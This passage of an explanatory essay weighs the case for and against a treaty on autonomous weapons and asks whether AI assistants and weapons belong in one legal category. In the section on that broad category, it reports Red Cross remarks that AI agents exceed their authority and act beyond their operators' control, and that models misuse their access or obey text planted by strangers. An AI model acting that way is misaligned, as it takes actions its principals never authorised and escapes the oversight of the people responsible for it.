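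Supporters also warn against delay. Stop Killer Robots says these weapons are fairly cheap to make and could spread quickly, and the UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals will get them. A treaty would not directly restrain a criminal gang, but it could restrict the governments and companies that supply it. Such restrictions would work better for finished munitions than for homemade ones, because anyone can buy a small drone, and Park and colleagues trained their drone pilot with public photographs.

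### The case against a treaty

Opponents can point out that the law of war already covers every weapon, including autonomous ones, and that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to check that a new weapon is lawful. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

States banned blinding lasers by name in 1995, before armies had made much use of them, even though the general rules already applied to them. A specific rule is most useful where lawyers disagree about the general one. Sari and the Red Cross, for example, disagree about how much of the duty to verify targets a machine may carry out after launch. A treaty could settle that question. Existing law is enough to condemn the worst attacks, but it gives an officer little guidance on how large an area to let a weapon search.

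A second argument is that machines may be more precise than people. The United States made this case to the expert group in a 2018 working paper on the technology's humanitarian benefits. Its examples included munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, and guidance that makes weapons more likely to hit the intended target. A machine does not fire out of fear or fatigue, and nobody dies if it waits too long to defend itself.

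These benefits are plausible, but some do not require a machine to select the target. A bomb can steer accurately towards a building that a person has chosen. A lower error rate also may not reduce the number of errors. If officers choose 100 targets and get 5% wrong, the army makes five wrong strikes. If software gets 2% wrong but lets the army strike 1,000 targets, the army makes 20 wrong strikes. The software would still be preferable if the extra strikes replaced heavier bombing, so the outcome depends on how an army uses its new speed. The Red Cross proposal would still allow predictable weapons that attack objects, which is where precise machines have the best record.

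The hardest objection to answer is that rivals will not comply. Cheating would be easy to hide, since outsiders can seldom tell whether a person or the software chose a target, and an army that gives up an effective weapon may lose to one that keeps it. In 2025, for example, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to withdraw from the mine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, a neighbour that had never joined it.

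The objection does not defeat every rule. The parties to the mine treaty had destroyed tens of millions of mines by then, and most of those states have stayed in the treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also weaken armies less than it appears to. Armies in Ukraine most need drones that keep following a target after jamming cuts the radio link. The UN characterisation probably doesn't cover such a drone if a pilot chose the target. A state that expects its enemy to cheat could keep these drones and still agree not to send autonomous weapons to search a town for people. It would be much less likely to give up autonomous defences against missiles, because a crew has only seconds to respond.

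### What one broad category reveals and hides

The Red Cross now cites the behaviour of civilian software in its argument about weapons. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) quotes the organisation as saying that AI systems are showing they can act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. The Red Cross concludes that states have no time to lose in setting rules for autonomous weapons. Excélsior reports that Laurent Gisel, who heads its weapons unit, also links the issue to AI agents that exceed their authority.

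This reasoning is sound for a weapon built around a general-purpose model, because evidence that such models misuse their access or obey text planted by a stranger is a good reason to worry about the weapon. The evidence has little bearing on Harpy or a ship's close-in gun, which have no language model and no passwords to misuse. They are dangerous because they can search in the wrong place or match the wrong object. The summer's incidents therefore strengthen the case for controlling a new kind of weapon, but states had reasons to restrict the older kinds long before those incidents.

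The best reason to study assistants and weapons together is that the same models are used in both. Scout AI starts from commercial models, and Claude was used in offices and then in military headquarters. A weakness that a bank discovers in its payment agent may also exist in an army's planning agent, but the army would not learn of it from the bank if the two agents were studied in separate fields with separate vocabularies. Logs of the sources an agent used, limits on its tools, and new tests after its memory changes are useful remedies in both settings.

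But the category does not distinguish systems by their purpose. Making a payment agent more reliable has almost no downside, but a more reliable munition can still be used in an attack that no one should have launched.

The legal questions differ as well. A passenger can agree to let an assistant spend €50 and can complain if it spends more. People under a drone's flight path have made no such agreement, and their protection comes from the law of war. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch says in Excélsior that people tolerate technology's mistakes in everyday life, but that a mistake on a battlefield can be a matter of life or death. A regulator who applied the same rules to both systems might be too strict with a calendar assistant or far too lax with a weapon.

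The effort to get 128 governments to agree on weapons that select and attack targets has lasted more than a decade and is not finished. Adding assistants, coding tools and planning software to those talks would create new disputes and give any state that wanted delay more ways to cause it. A treaty that covered only weapons containing AI agents would be too narrow, because it would miss mines and other simple weapons that choose targets without AI.

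For these reasons, a single legal code looks like a mistake, but shared engineering standards do not. NIST's work on identity or Singapore's advice on limiting tools could help an army as much as a bank, though neither could be used to decide whether the army may attack. CSIS suggests that buyers ask what a system can start by itself and who must approve it. These questions are useful for both personal assistants and autonomous weapons, but the acceptable answers are different.

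Looking at the whole range exposes a gap that is easy to miss when considering only assistants or only autonomous weapons. When an army uses a language model to rank targets, the EU AI Act does not apply because the purpose is military. The UN characterisation does not apply either, because an officer formally selects the target. That leaves the general law of war, the army's own policies and any terms the supplier negotiated into its contract. The November mandate concerns autonomous weapons, so the talks may well run until 2028 without covering target-ranking systems, the kind that general-purpose models have so far changed most.
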